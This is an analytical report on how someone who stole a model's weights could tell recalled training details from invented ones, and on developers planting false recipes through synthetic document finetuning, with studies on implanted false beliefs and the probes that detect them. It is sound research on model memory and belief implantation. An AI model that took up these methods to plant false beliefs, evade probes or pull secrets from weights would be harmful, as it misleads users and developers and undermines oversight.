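A test that uses probabilities, not just rank, can in principle get stronger evidence from a short answer, but the answer's score can't rise far above the threshold. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B correctly predicted the next token for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the passages it had never seen. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, testing one token identified only about 0.5% of the training passages, compared with about 2.7% for 50 tokens.

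A thief would therefore do better to test a long stretch of a configuration file than a single setting. But strong evidence that the model memorized the whole passage is weaker evidence that each number in it is right. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of reproducing a 50-token stretch exactly, and changing one digit of the learning rate makes the text a thousand times less probable. The altered text still has a probability of 0.05%, far above the 50-token threshold from Wikipedia, so it would pass with the wrong learning rate. Cooper and colleagues also scored passages allowing up to five token changes, enough to replace the learning rate completely.

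The thief could deal with this by first testing whether the model has stored the passage, then comparing different values in place of the number. If the passage is stored, the true value should score well above the others. This works only if the model has stored a whole passage, so it would not help with a detail that the model can reproduce only as an isolated fact.

### How many accepted details would be real

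The chance that an answer is a real memory depends on both its p-value and the share of genuine items among those tested, as with extracted system prompts. A p-value of 0.4% therefore does not mean that the answer has a 99.6% chance of being a real memory.

Suppose a thief has 1,000 answers, of which the model recalled 100 and invented 900, and applies a test that detects 50% of recalled details and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Fifty recalled details and nine invented ones pass, so about 85% of the details that pass were recalled. If the model recalled only 10 of the 1,000, five recalled details and about 10 invented ones pass, and the share falls to 34%. The table shows how this share changes with a stricter or weaker test.

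| Recalled details among 1,000 answers | 1% false positives, 50% detected | 0.1% false positives, 50% detected | 1% false positives, 5% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% | 5% |

The middle column is optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally also detects fewer true details. The right-hand column may be closer to what a thief could expect for single numbers, but nobody has measured this.

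A thief could estimate the share of recalled details without the developer's records. Cooper and colleagues estimate how much a model has memorised by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of candidates that pass. If 59 of 1,000 answers pass at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10 are probably inventions, so most of the 59 are real. If only 15 pass, the thief can conclude very little. A test with 999 controls would accept 15 or more of 1,000 invented answers about 15% of the time, so the model may not have recalled any of the 15. These estimates assume that the invented runs are well matched to the real ones.

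The false-positive rate applies to each answer separately, so testing more answers raises the chance of accepting at least one invention. A thief who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any invention among 1,000 answers can divide 5% by 1,000, a method called the Bonferroni correction. The resulting rate of 0.005% per answer requires at least 19,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues consider the correction impractical for their own work, where controls have to come from real documents. A thief can easily make up run names as controls, so the main drawback would be that such a strict test rejects some true details.

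The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of inventions among the accepted answers instead of trying to exclude them all. The thief sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the rth p-value is at most r × δ ÷ J, and accepts the first r answers. Here J is the number of answers and δ is the tolerable share of inventions. With 999 controls, no p-value can be lower than 1 in 1,000, so for 1,000 answers and a tolerable share of 10%, the thief accepts either no answers or at least ten.

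Cooper and colleagues cite a proof for this procedure that requires the scores of the invented answers to be independent of one another. A thief's questions would often break that condition, because many would concern the same training run. If the model confuses that run with another, it may give the wrong learning rate, batch size and token count with equal confidence, and all three could pass together.

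## What calculations and small experiments can confirm

A thief can also check a stolen model's answer against the weight files, simple arithmetic, and their own training runs. These checks mostly show whether a claimed recipe is possible and whether it works, but rarely whether the model remembered it.

### Checks that need no training

The thief can settle some claims about the stolen model itself by checking its files. If an answer lists 96 layers but the weight file has 80, the answer is wrong. But the training details a model has stored would mostly be about earlier models, whose files the thief may not have.

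Weights also hold some evidence about the *optimizer*, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam and its variant AdamW have long been the usual choices, and Muon is a newer one. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared attention weights trained with Muon and with Adam, and found that Muon's had a higher *stable rank* throughout training:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ÷ σ₁²

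The σ values measure how strongly a table of weights amplifies its input in different directions, and σ₁ is the largest. A table with four equal σ values has a stable rank of 4, while one with σ values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.03. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also found that Muon spreads the weights more evenly across directions, whatever random numbers training starts from. A thief could use this to test a claim that the developer used Muon, but would need similar models trained with each optimizer for comparison.

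Recovering other training details this way is harder. In a small pilot experiment, *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) used simple regressions to partly recover measures of a network's training phase from its weights. The regressions needed a collection of networks with known training histories, which a thief would not have for a frontier developer's models.

Arithmetic can test claims about any model. The standard estimate of the computing needed for training is

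training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating the gradients costs about twice as much again, which gives six operations in all. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this approach and ignored the attention operation, which typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models it analysed. For a mixture of experts, N should include only the parameters that process each token, as it does in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

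Suppose a recipe from the stolen model describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 30 days, using 2,048 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. (For a real 70-billion-parameter model, *Apertus* (2025) reports a similar total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ from a more detailed count.) Together the chips perform about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the run would take about 89 days. Finishing in 30 days would take about 6,100 chips, so at least one of the recipe's numbers is wrong, but the calculation can't show which. A claim of 120 days would be less suspicious, because hardware faults and restarts can lengthen a run.

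The figures in real training records are normally consistent with each other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes Meta's account of training its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each of 2,048 chips processed about 380 tokens a second, and the run took about 21 days. At that rate, processing 1.4 trillion tokens would take 20.8 days.

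An invented recipe also passes this check if its numbers are consistent. A model that has learned the rule can calculate the 89 days itself and add them to a description of a run that never took place. A model's size also doesn't determine how many tokens it was trained on. *UberWeb* lists a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a Qwen3 model of the same size with 36 trillion. The check is more useful if the thief knows one of the numbers from another source, such as a press report on how many chips the developer had at the time.

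### What carries over from small models to large ones

To find out whether a recipe works, the thief has to train a model, and small models take far less compute. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

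The best learning rate normally changes with a model's width, the number of units in each layer. A unit adds up signals from all n units in the layer below. If an update changes all n of its weights by a similar amount, and the changes reinforce each other, their combined effect is proportional to n. A rate that suits a narrow model can therefore be far too high for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes an image classifier whose best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192.

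That paper's solution was *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, which adjusts each layer's learning rate and initial weights so that an update has about the same effect at any width. Engineers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Copying settings from a 40-million-parameter model produced a large model that beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. *Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay, which both limit overfitting, among the settings that do not transfer, and it warns that the best values may change with the data.

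Companies use the method. *Toto 2.0* (2026) tuned one small forecasting model and used its settings for five larger sizes without retuning. A thief could do the reverse and use a small model to test a setting claimed for a large one.

To use a recalled learning rate in a large run, the thief also needs to know whether the developer used μP, because that changes what a rate of 3e-4 means. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that μP makes to a standard transformer. Nearly all of the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and that change alone made transfer work about as well as full μP. A stolen model might give the correct overall learning rate but omit the embedding layer's rate, and the thief's large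 run could then be unstable.

Depth and batch size matter as well:

- *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) tuned a 12-block image model and moved its learning rate to models of other depths. The unchanged rate was typically wrong by a factor of about two. Scaling it by depth to the power of −3/2 reduced the typical error to about 14%.
- In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best rate was about 1.5 with a batch size of 64 but only 0.5 to 0.7 with a batch size of 8. (These rates are on μP's scale, so they are not comparable with 3e-4.) The shift was the same at both widths tested, so a thief could correct for it, but only if the developer's batch size was also known.

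Small models can also reproduce some training failures of large ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, studied two problems that other teams had met in large models. In one, the scores that attention uses to weigh tokens grow too large. In the other, the model's raw output scores drift to very negative values. Both appeared in small models when the learning rate was high enough, in one case in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The fixes used on large models also worked on the small ones. Wortsman and colleagues used the growth of the attention scores in small models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed it. They studied slow divergence, not the sudden spikes in prediction error that can also interrupt a run.

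A thief who tunes small models badly can draw the wrong conclusions from them. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's *loss*, or prediction error, from its size and the amount of training data. Lourie and colleagues tried to fit one to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law appeared with 64 combinations but was accurate only with 256. A thief who tested a stolen technique with only a handful of settings might therefore reject it because of poor tuning.

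Lourie and colleagues also found that larger models are easier to tune. The share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Wortsman and colleagues had instead found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different methods. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the drop in performance over learning rates from 3e-4 to 0.3, including extremes at which training can fail, and trained every size for the same number of steps. Lourie and colleagues counted good settings and gave larger models more data. A thief who starts near a sensible value probably has the easier task that Lourie and colleagues describe.

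### Telling a gain from noise

Engineers start training from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses. A thief who compares a stolen technique with a standard one has to allow for this variation.

Suppose the stolen model states that a technique lowers the loss by 0.01, and the thief's tests show exactly that difference. If repeated runs have a standard deviation s and the thief makes n runs with the technique and n without it, the standard error of the difference is

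standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

With s = 0.005 and four runs on each side, the standard error is about 0.0035. The gain is then about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is fairly good evidence that it is real. With one run on each side, the gain is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which chance could easily produce.

The real spread between runs can be larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens and measured a standard deviation of about 0.008. With that spread, four runs on each side would put the gain only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the thief would need 11 runs on each side to get back to 2.8. Fixing the seed (the number that determines the random choices) does not remove all the variation. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeats with the same nominal seed still differed by up to 0.0029.

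Benchmark scores can vary even more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens that differed only in their random seeds. The differences remained substantial when the order of the data was fixed. The usual error bars do not cover this variation, because they reflect only the limited number of test questions. In the post-training experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

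A thief who read about *pre-pretraining* in a stolen model's output and tried it once on a small model could easily give up on it. In this technique, a model first trains on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, and then on ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested it in several human languages, with three runs of each setup, and found unexpectedly high variance. For models with 154 million parameters, most of the artificial languages gave a steady gain in English, but the gains in other languages were often inconsistent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a version of the technique at 3 billion parameters, and the main gain kept its direction and size across three seeds.

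Even well-funded researchers cannot repeat every experiment. The 3-billion-parameter experiments used about a trillion tokens, so most configurations ran only once. A thief with many claims to test would reach the same limit sooner.

### Choosing training data

Small experiments are a useful but imperfect guide to choosing training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination of dataset and size. When two datasets were compared, the better one at 150 million parameters was also better at a billion in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computing.

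This means a thief would get about one comparison in five wrong. Some of these errors come from noise, since the accuracy of the billion-parameter models varied between seeds by as much as two percentage points for some datasets. Others occur because one dataset really is better for small models and another for large ones.

Training settings can also reverse the result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a public dataset with a version with more duplicates removed. On a model with 125 million parameters, the original was better at one ordinary learning rate, but the filtered version was better at a slightly higher one. A thief checking a claim such as "stricter removal of duplicates made the model worse" could get either answer, depending on the learning rate.

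To remedy this, they trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The models then learn much less, but their results rank datasets more reliably. With very small steps, the improvement from an update depends mainly on how well the training text matches the test text. With larger steps, it also depends on the curvature of the loss, which can change the ranking. Across 23 datasets, the low rate raised the rank correlation between the small models and carefully tuned billion-parameter models to above 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings.

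This is encouraging for a thief who has the datasets or can rebuild them from a description, but it has been shown only up to a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues warn that their methods do not extend to choosing data, because two models with the same loss may have different abilities if they were trained on different text.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some techniques help large models much more than small ones. The fall in computing needs described in the first section amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which techniques produced it.

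Researchers removed modern techniques from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most techniques reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from the older LSTM architecture to the transformer, predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Techniques can overlap, so a thief who tests each stolen technique separately may overestimate their combined gain.

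The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at one level of performance, 29-fold at a better one, and 352-fold when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. The other technique that depended on scale was a rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and data. An influential 2020 paper had advised growing the number of parameters much faster than the data, and a 2022 paper showed that the two should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to transformers and the 2022 rule together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

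If the developer's best secrets are like these, small tests would badly underestimate their benefits. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some techniques make small models worse and large ones better. A thief who kept only what worked on a small model would discard such techniques.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The scaling experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a very long extrapolation, and it is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. The study did not test changes to the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests another possible reason: developers looked for techniques suited to large models because their computing budgets were growing. That explanation would not help a thief, since a frontier developer's internal techniques would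 have been selected in the same way.

Small experiments can also make a technique look better than it is at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, many of which had been advertised as 1.4 to 2 times faster. When all of them were carefully tuned, the best were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster on models with 1.2 billion. Which of two optimizers was ahead could also change during a run, so stopping early to save money could lead to choosing the wrong one.

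### Long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, has become a large part of many recipes and is harder to test cheaply. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on finding out how its results grow with computing. They fitted each run with the curve

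R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

where R is the share of test problems solved after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. M is the computing needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steep the curve is.

A recipe can improve quickly at first but have a low ceiling. Suppose two hypothetical recipes both have an R₀ of 0 and a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of that after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of that after 3,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 25% to 15%. The second overtakes it after 9,000 GPU-hours.

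Khatri and colleagues found such reversals in real recipes, but the curve can predict them. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits unstable. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to a run with an 8-billion-parameter model up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A thief could therefore test a claimed reinforcement learning recipe without running it to the end, but the test would still take thousands of GPU-hours.

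Small details can matter a lot at this stage. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Such a detail might well appear in passing in a stolen model's output, but a thief would have little reason to single it out from a list of minor settings before testing it.

### What a working setting shows about the developer

Many settings may work besides the one the developer used, so a working setting was not necessarily recalled. Suppose a stolen model gives 100 settings, of which it recalled 20 and invented 80. If all the recalled settings work, and the invented ones work as often as Lourie and colleagues' random settings did at 134 million parameters, about 42 settings pass and fewer than half of those are recalled. The recalled share would probably be even lower, because a model's inventions resemble published recipes and should work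 more often than random settings. A stricter test would help only until the differences between settings become smaller than the noise.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs matched on their effective learning rate, which is broadly the size of each update relative to the weights. The matched runs' losses differed by less than those of identical runs with different random seeds. Two recipes with different stated learning rates can have the same effective rate, and in that case even a perfect record of the loss would not show which recipe the developer used.

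A true setting can also fail the test, because developers sometimes choose poor settings. OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3 included a learning rate for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that changing only that rate could make training up to twice as fast. A thief who judged the published rate by its performance might have concluded that it was invented.

Experiments are least useful for checking records of failed training runs. Suppose the stolen model outputs a record of a run that diverged because its attention scores grew too large, along with a fix. A thief could follow Wortsman and colleagues and reproduce the failure in a small model. This would show that the explanation is sound and that the fix works, but both the problem and the fix have been in the published literature since 2023, so the model could have invented the whole incident from that literature.

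## Whether a developer can plant false recipes that pass as real

So far, the false details in a stolen model's answers have been accidents, but a developer could also plant some deliberately by training the model on false accounts of the developer's own work. People who defend computer networks have long done something similar with decoy documents, which are false files left for intruders to find.

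Tests of memory would accept most of these planted claims, because the weights store them. In the earlier example of 100 recalled and 900 invented answers, about 85% of the answers that passed were recalled. Suppose the developer had planted 100 of the 900 false answers, and planted answers passed as often as recalled ones. Then 50 recalled, 50 planted and eight invented answers would pass, and the recalled share would fall to 46%. A stricter threshold would remove the invented answers but still leave as many planted answers as recalled ones.

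### How planting works

The main method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly it fixes false claims in a model. Suppose a developer used their method to make a model state that the run Heron-4 had a peak learning rate of 6.1e-4, when the true rate was 2.73e-4. The work would have four steps:

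1. The developer writes several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. They might explain why the team chose the higher rate and how the run went.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as design notes and code reviews. It then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them in full and revises them.
3. The developer puts the same short tag at the start of every document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
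4. The developer trains the model to predict the text, as in pretraining, but does not score it on the tag.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, for each claim. Writing them cost about $80 per claim with one small commercial model and $16 with another. At 20 million tokens per claim, a thousand planted claims would take 20 billion tokens, or 2% of the trillion tokens of internal material that Google used for its engineers' model. Fewer documents may be enough, since most claims began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

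Unconvincing documents could still plant a claim. It mattered more that they stated it directly and agreed with each other. When the documents were more varied, the model applied the claim more widely. For all but the most absurd claims, planting worked about as well even when every document began with a notice that it was false text meant to mislead a model.

### Tests on 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims into four classes by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

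| Class | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |

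None of the claims was about a training recipe. The closest was a subtle one, a made-up theorem that all neural networks above a certain size reach equivalent solutions, whatever random weights they start from.

For comparison, the researchers tried stating the claim in a system prompt and directly editing the weights where a fact seems to be stored. Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompting and synthetic documents both got the model to use a claim in related tasks. For example, after training on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the model applied it when writing code for a smart oven.

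The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often gave up claims that came from a prompt. It kept most claims learned from synthetic documents, except for some of the egregious ones, and longer reasoning made little difference. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A thief therefore could not expect to expose a plausible planted claim by challenging the model.

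The researchers also used probes to examine the model's internals. A standard probe trained on general knowledge classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims.

They then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained probes to separate true from false on all of these subjects except the one being tested. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims.

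Five claims per class is a small sample, and the after-cutoff results need particular care. The researchers picked surprising real events, and the false version was often that the event had not happened, so the original model already favoured many of the false claims.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers cannot assume a model believes a planted claim, because the model may be playing a role or answer differently in another context. This is a serious problem for studying what models believe, but it matters less for a decoy, which works as long as the model's answers and the thief's measurements look right.

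### Which class a false recipe belongs to

A false learning rate for a private run doesn't contradict science or any public record. It resembles an after-cutoff claim if the true rate is missing from the training data, and a before-cutoff claim if the data also contains the true rate. These two classes were the hardest to detect.

Plausible false claims are also easier to plant. The probability that the original model gave to the false version of a claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well planting worked, on most measures. A false rate of 6.1e-4 should therefore be much easier to plant than a rate of 6. Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, planted claims held at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

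Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated claims, but a recipe is a set of connected numbers. A planted token count has to agree with the planted model size, number of chips and length of the run, or simple arithmetic will expose it. Writing all the documents from a single detailed description should help keep them consistent, though nobody has tested this on a recipe.

### What could give a planted claim away

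The probes that caught most of the false claims may have detected the style of the synthetic documents as well as the falsity of the claims. Those documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and one of the probes responded partly to whether a statement seemed normal or unusual. Slocum and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model disbelieved the claims. The difference would not matter to a thief, because a mark of synthetic text is just as useful for finding false claims if only those claims carry it.

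The researchers had planted true claims in the same way so that style alone would not reveal the false ones. When they trained the probe without the true claims, it caught more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, but two of the five still often passed, as did all of the after-cutoff claims. This version is closer to the thief's situation, because engineers would have written most of the real records and a model the false ones. The developer could hide this difference in style by also generating synthetic documents about true settings.

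Training such a probe requires examples of planted claims, which a thief would not have at first. The thief could make some by planting claims in a copy of the model, but no one has shown that a probe trained on one party's planted claims can detect another's.

Simpler methods sometimes worked too. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted claim. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone planting a claim this way not to present it as surprising in the documents, and a careful developer would follow that advice. The researchers also compared a small model's activations on unrelated web text before and after planting, and the difference revealed the planted subject. A thief who had also taken an earlier version of the model could try the same comparison. Mixing more ordinary text into the training data weakened the signal.

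Repetition may also help a thief spot planted settings. A real setting from a minor experiment might appear in one or two files, while a planted one would appear in thousands of documents. A thief might therefore distrust an obscure detail that the model recalls as reliably as a well-known fact. This is an inference that no published experiment has tested.

### What planting would cost the developer

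The developer's own researchers would use the same model. A false learning rate would waste their time, and a report of a failure that never happened could put them off a useful method.

Planting a false claim may also make the model less reliable on other subjects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on synthetic documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, although their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. This could make a thief's comparison with invented training runs less reliable, if the model began to answer confidently about runs that never happened.

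The developer's researchers can look up the truth. When Slocum and colleagues gave a model a web search result containing the true account, it repeated the planted claim much less often. An assistant connected to the developer's real records should therefore usually give the right setting, while a thief who copied only the weights would not have those records. The assistant could still mislead researchers when it answers without checking the records. The developer could instead give its researchers a clean copy of the model, but a thief might steal that copy.

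Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment shows how far a prompt can override what a model has stored. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag in the system prompt stating each document's fact. They then tested the model with new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

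The effect was weaker when a user pushed back. It was also weak for events after the knowledge cutoff, because the model tended to attribute those facts to the prompt. A false fact in the prompt gives no protection against a thief who has the weights, because the thief writes the prompts. A developer could use the same training in reverse, with the false recipe in the weights and the true one in the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

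Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that a model internally treated a fact as false. They translated the model's activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". Many of these words appeared when the original model was given a false fact. Few appeared for that fact in a model trained on synthetic documents about it, but they still appeared for other false facts. This is further evidence that a planted claim can look genuine in a model's activations, at least when the model is small.

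### When the true recipe is still in the training data

A developer that can remove every true record of a recipe from the training data has little need for decoys, because the weights then contain no recipe to steal. Decoys matter most when the true records stay in, and the model may then recall either the true recipe or the false one.

Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that models settle such conflicts by how often each claim appears or by how reliable its source looks. In their own tests, the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Frequency would favour the developer, since thousands of false files would outnumber a few real ones. The before-cutoff claims also show that planting can override a true account, even of a widely reported event such as the Kansas vote.

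Overriding an answer does not necessarily erase the old one. In one test, a reasoning model trained on the false baking temperature mentioned that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. A thief who compared the probabilities the model assigned to many learning rates might find that both 2.73e-4 and 6.1e-4 stood out for Heron-4. The thief would not know which was true but would have only two values to try.

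### Which false claims would last

A rival laboratory would soon reject a false learning rate if a small experiment showed that it worked badly, but the rate could mislead an intelligence analyst for much longer.

Claims that are expensive to test make better decoys. For example, the developer could plant a false account of how a technique behaves at large scale, or a false report that a useful data-filtering method had failed. But a report like that would also do the most harm inside the company if its own assistant repeated it to a researcher who did not check it. The developer would have to keep a reliable list of its planted claims, and a thief who obtained that list could discard them all.

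### Who uses the method

Developers already use synthetic document finetuning, but the uses they describe have aims other than planting false recipes. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, to shape the model's values. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers also use the method to build models with known false beliefs or hidden habits, so they can test safety audits on them.

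Sutradhar and Roger describe earlier work that replaced dangerous knowledge in a model with plausible falsehoods, so that anyone who asked for it would get a wrong answer. This is the closest published work to a decoy recipe, which would apply the same idea to a trade secret. Neither Sutradhar and Roger nor Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted documents protect a developer against theft. A developer that used decoys would have good reason to keep them secret, so a lack of public examples would be weak evidence that they are rare.

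## How much the uncertainty costs the thief

A thief who cannot tell recalled details from invented ones wastes experiments and loses details and time. Nobody has measured these losses, but a simple mathematical model with illustrative numbers shows what they depend on. The model assumes that one test settles whether a detail is true. This makes the thief's task easier than it really is, because an experiment mostly shows whether a setting works, not whether the detail is true.

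### Tests per true detail

Suppose a stolen model outputs 200 details about its developer's training runs, and 40 of them are true. Testing all 200 takes five tests per true detail. If the thief first applies a filter that keeps 70% of the true details and 10% of the false ones, 28 true and 16 false details remain. The thief then runs 44 tests, or about 1.6 per true detail, but loses 12 true details.

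The filter helps much less if many of the false details are self-consistent errors. If half of the false details pass, the thief has to run 108 tests to find the same 28 true ones, or about 3.9 each. In general,

tests per true detail = 1 + (f ÷ t) × (1 − π) ÷ π

where π is the share of details that are true, and t and f are the shares of true and false details that the filter keeps. The 1 is the test of the true detail itself, and the rest is waste. Planted claims that pass the filter raise f in the same way as self-consistent errors.

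The cost of this waste depends on the size of the model that the thief has to train for each test. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gives figures for very small models in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. Over two weeks, two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs for one version of the contest, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or about 1.4 chip-hours per run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip. At $2 an hour, each run would cost about $3.

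The contest model has 124 million parameters. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to train. The table is calculated for a thief who makes four runs for each claim, plus four of a standard recipe for comparison.

| Model size | One run | Filter passes 10% of false details (180 runs) | Filter passes 50% (436 runs) | No filter (804 runs) |
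|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | $3 | $540 | $1,300 | $2,400 |
| 1.24 billion | $300 | $54,000 | $130,000 | $240,000 |
| 12.4 billion | $30,000 | $5.4 million | $13 million | $24 million |
| 124 billion | $3 million | $540 million | $1.3 billion | $2.4 billion |

When a very small model can test a claim, the uncertainty costs the thief almost nothing, and a filter is hardly worth building. A good filter saves the thief nearly $2 billion when the test needs a model with 124 billion parameters. The uncertainty therefore hinders the thief mainly on claims that small runs cannot settle, such as claims about techniques that only help large models.

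### Searching without the stolen answers

A rival laboratory would run experiments even if it had stolen nothing, so the cost of the thief's uncertainty should be compared with the cost of those experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models made up 9.6% of that spending. Over roughly the following year, the share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

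A complete stolen recipe that the thief knew was correct could in principle save most of this other spending. Denain and Wu make a similar point about any competitor that learns what works at the frontier. By OpenAI's figures, someone who needed only the final runs would pay about a tenth of the total. A real thief would save less, because a recipe doesn't replace synthetic data and a laboratory that wants to improve on the recipe still has to experiment.

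Laboratories also learn from each other without theft. Denain and Wu's examples include publications, rumours and training on another model's outputs. They reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show how much a borrowed recipe saves.

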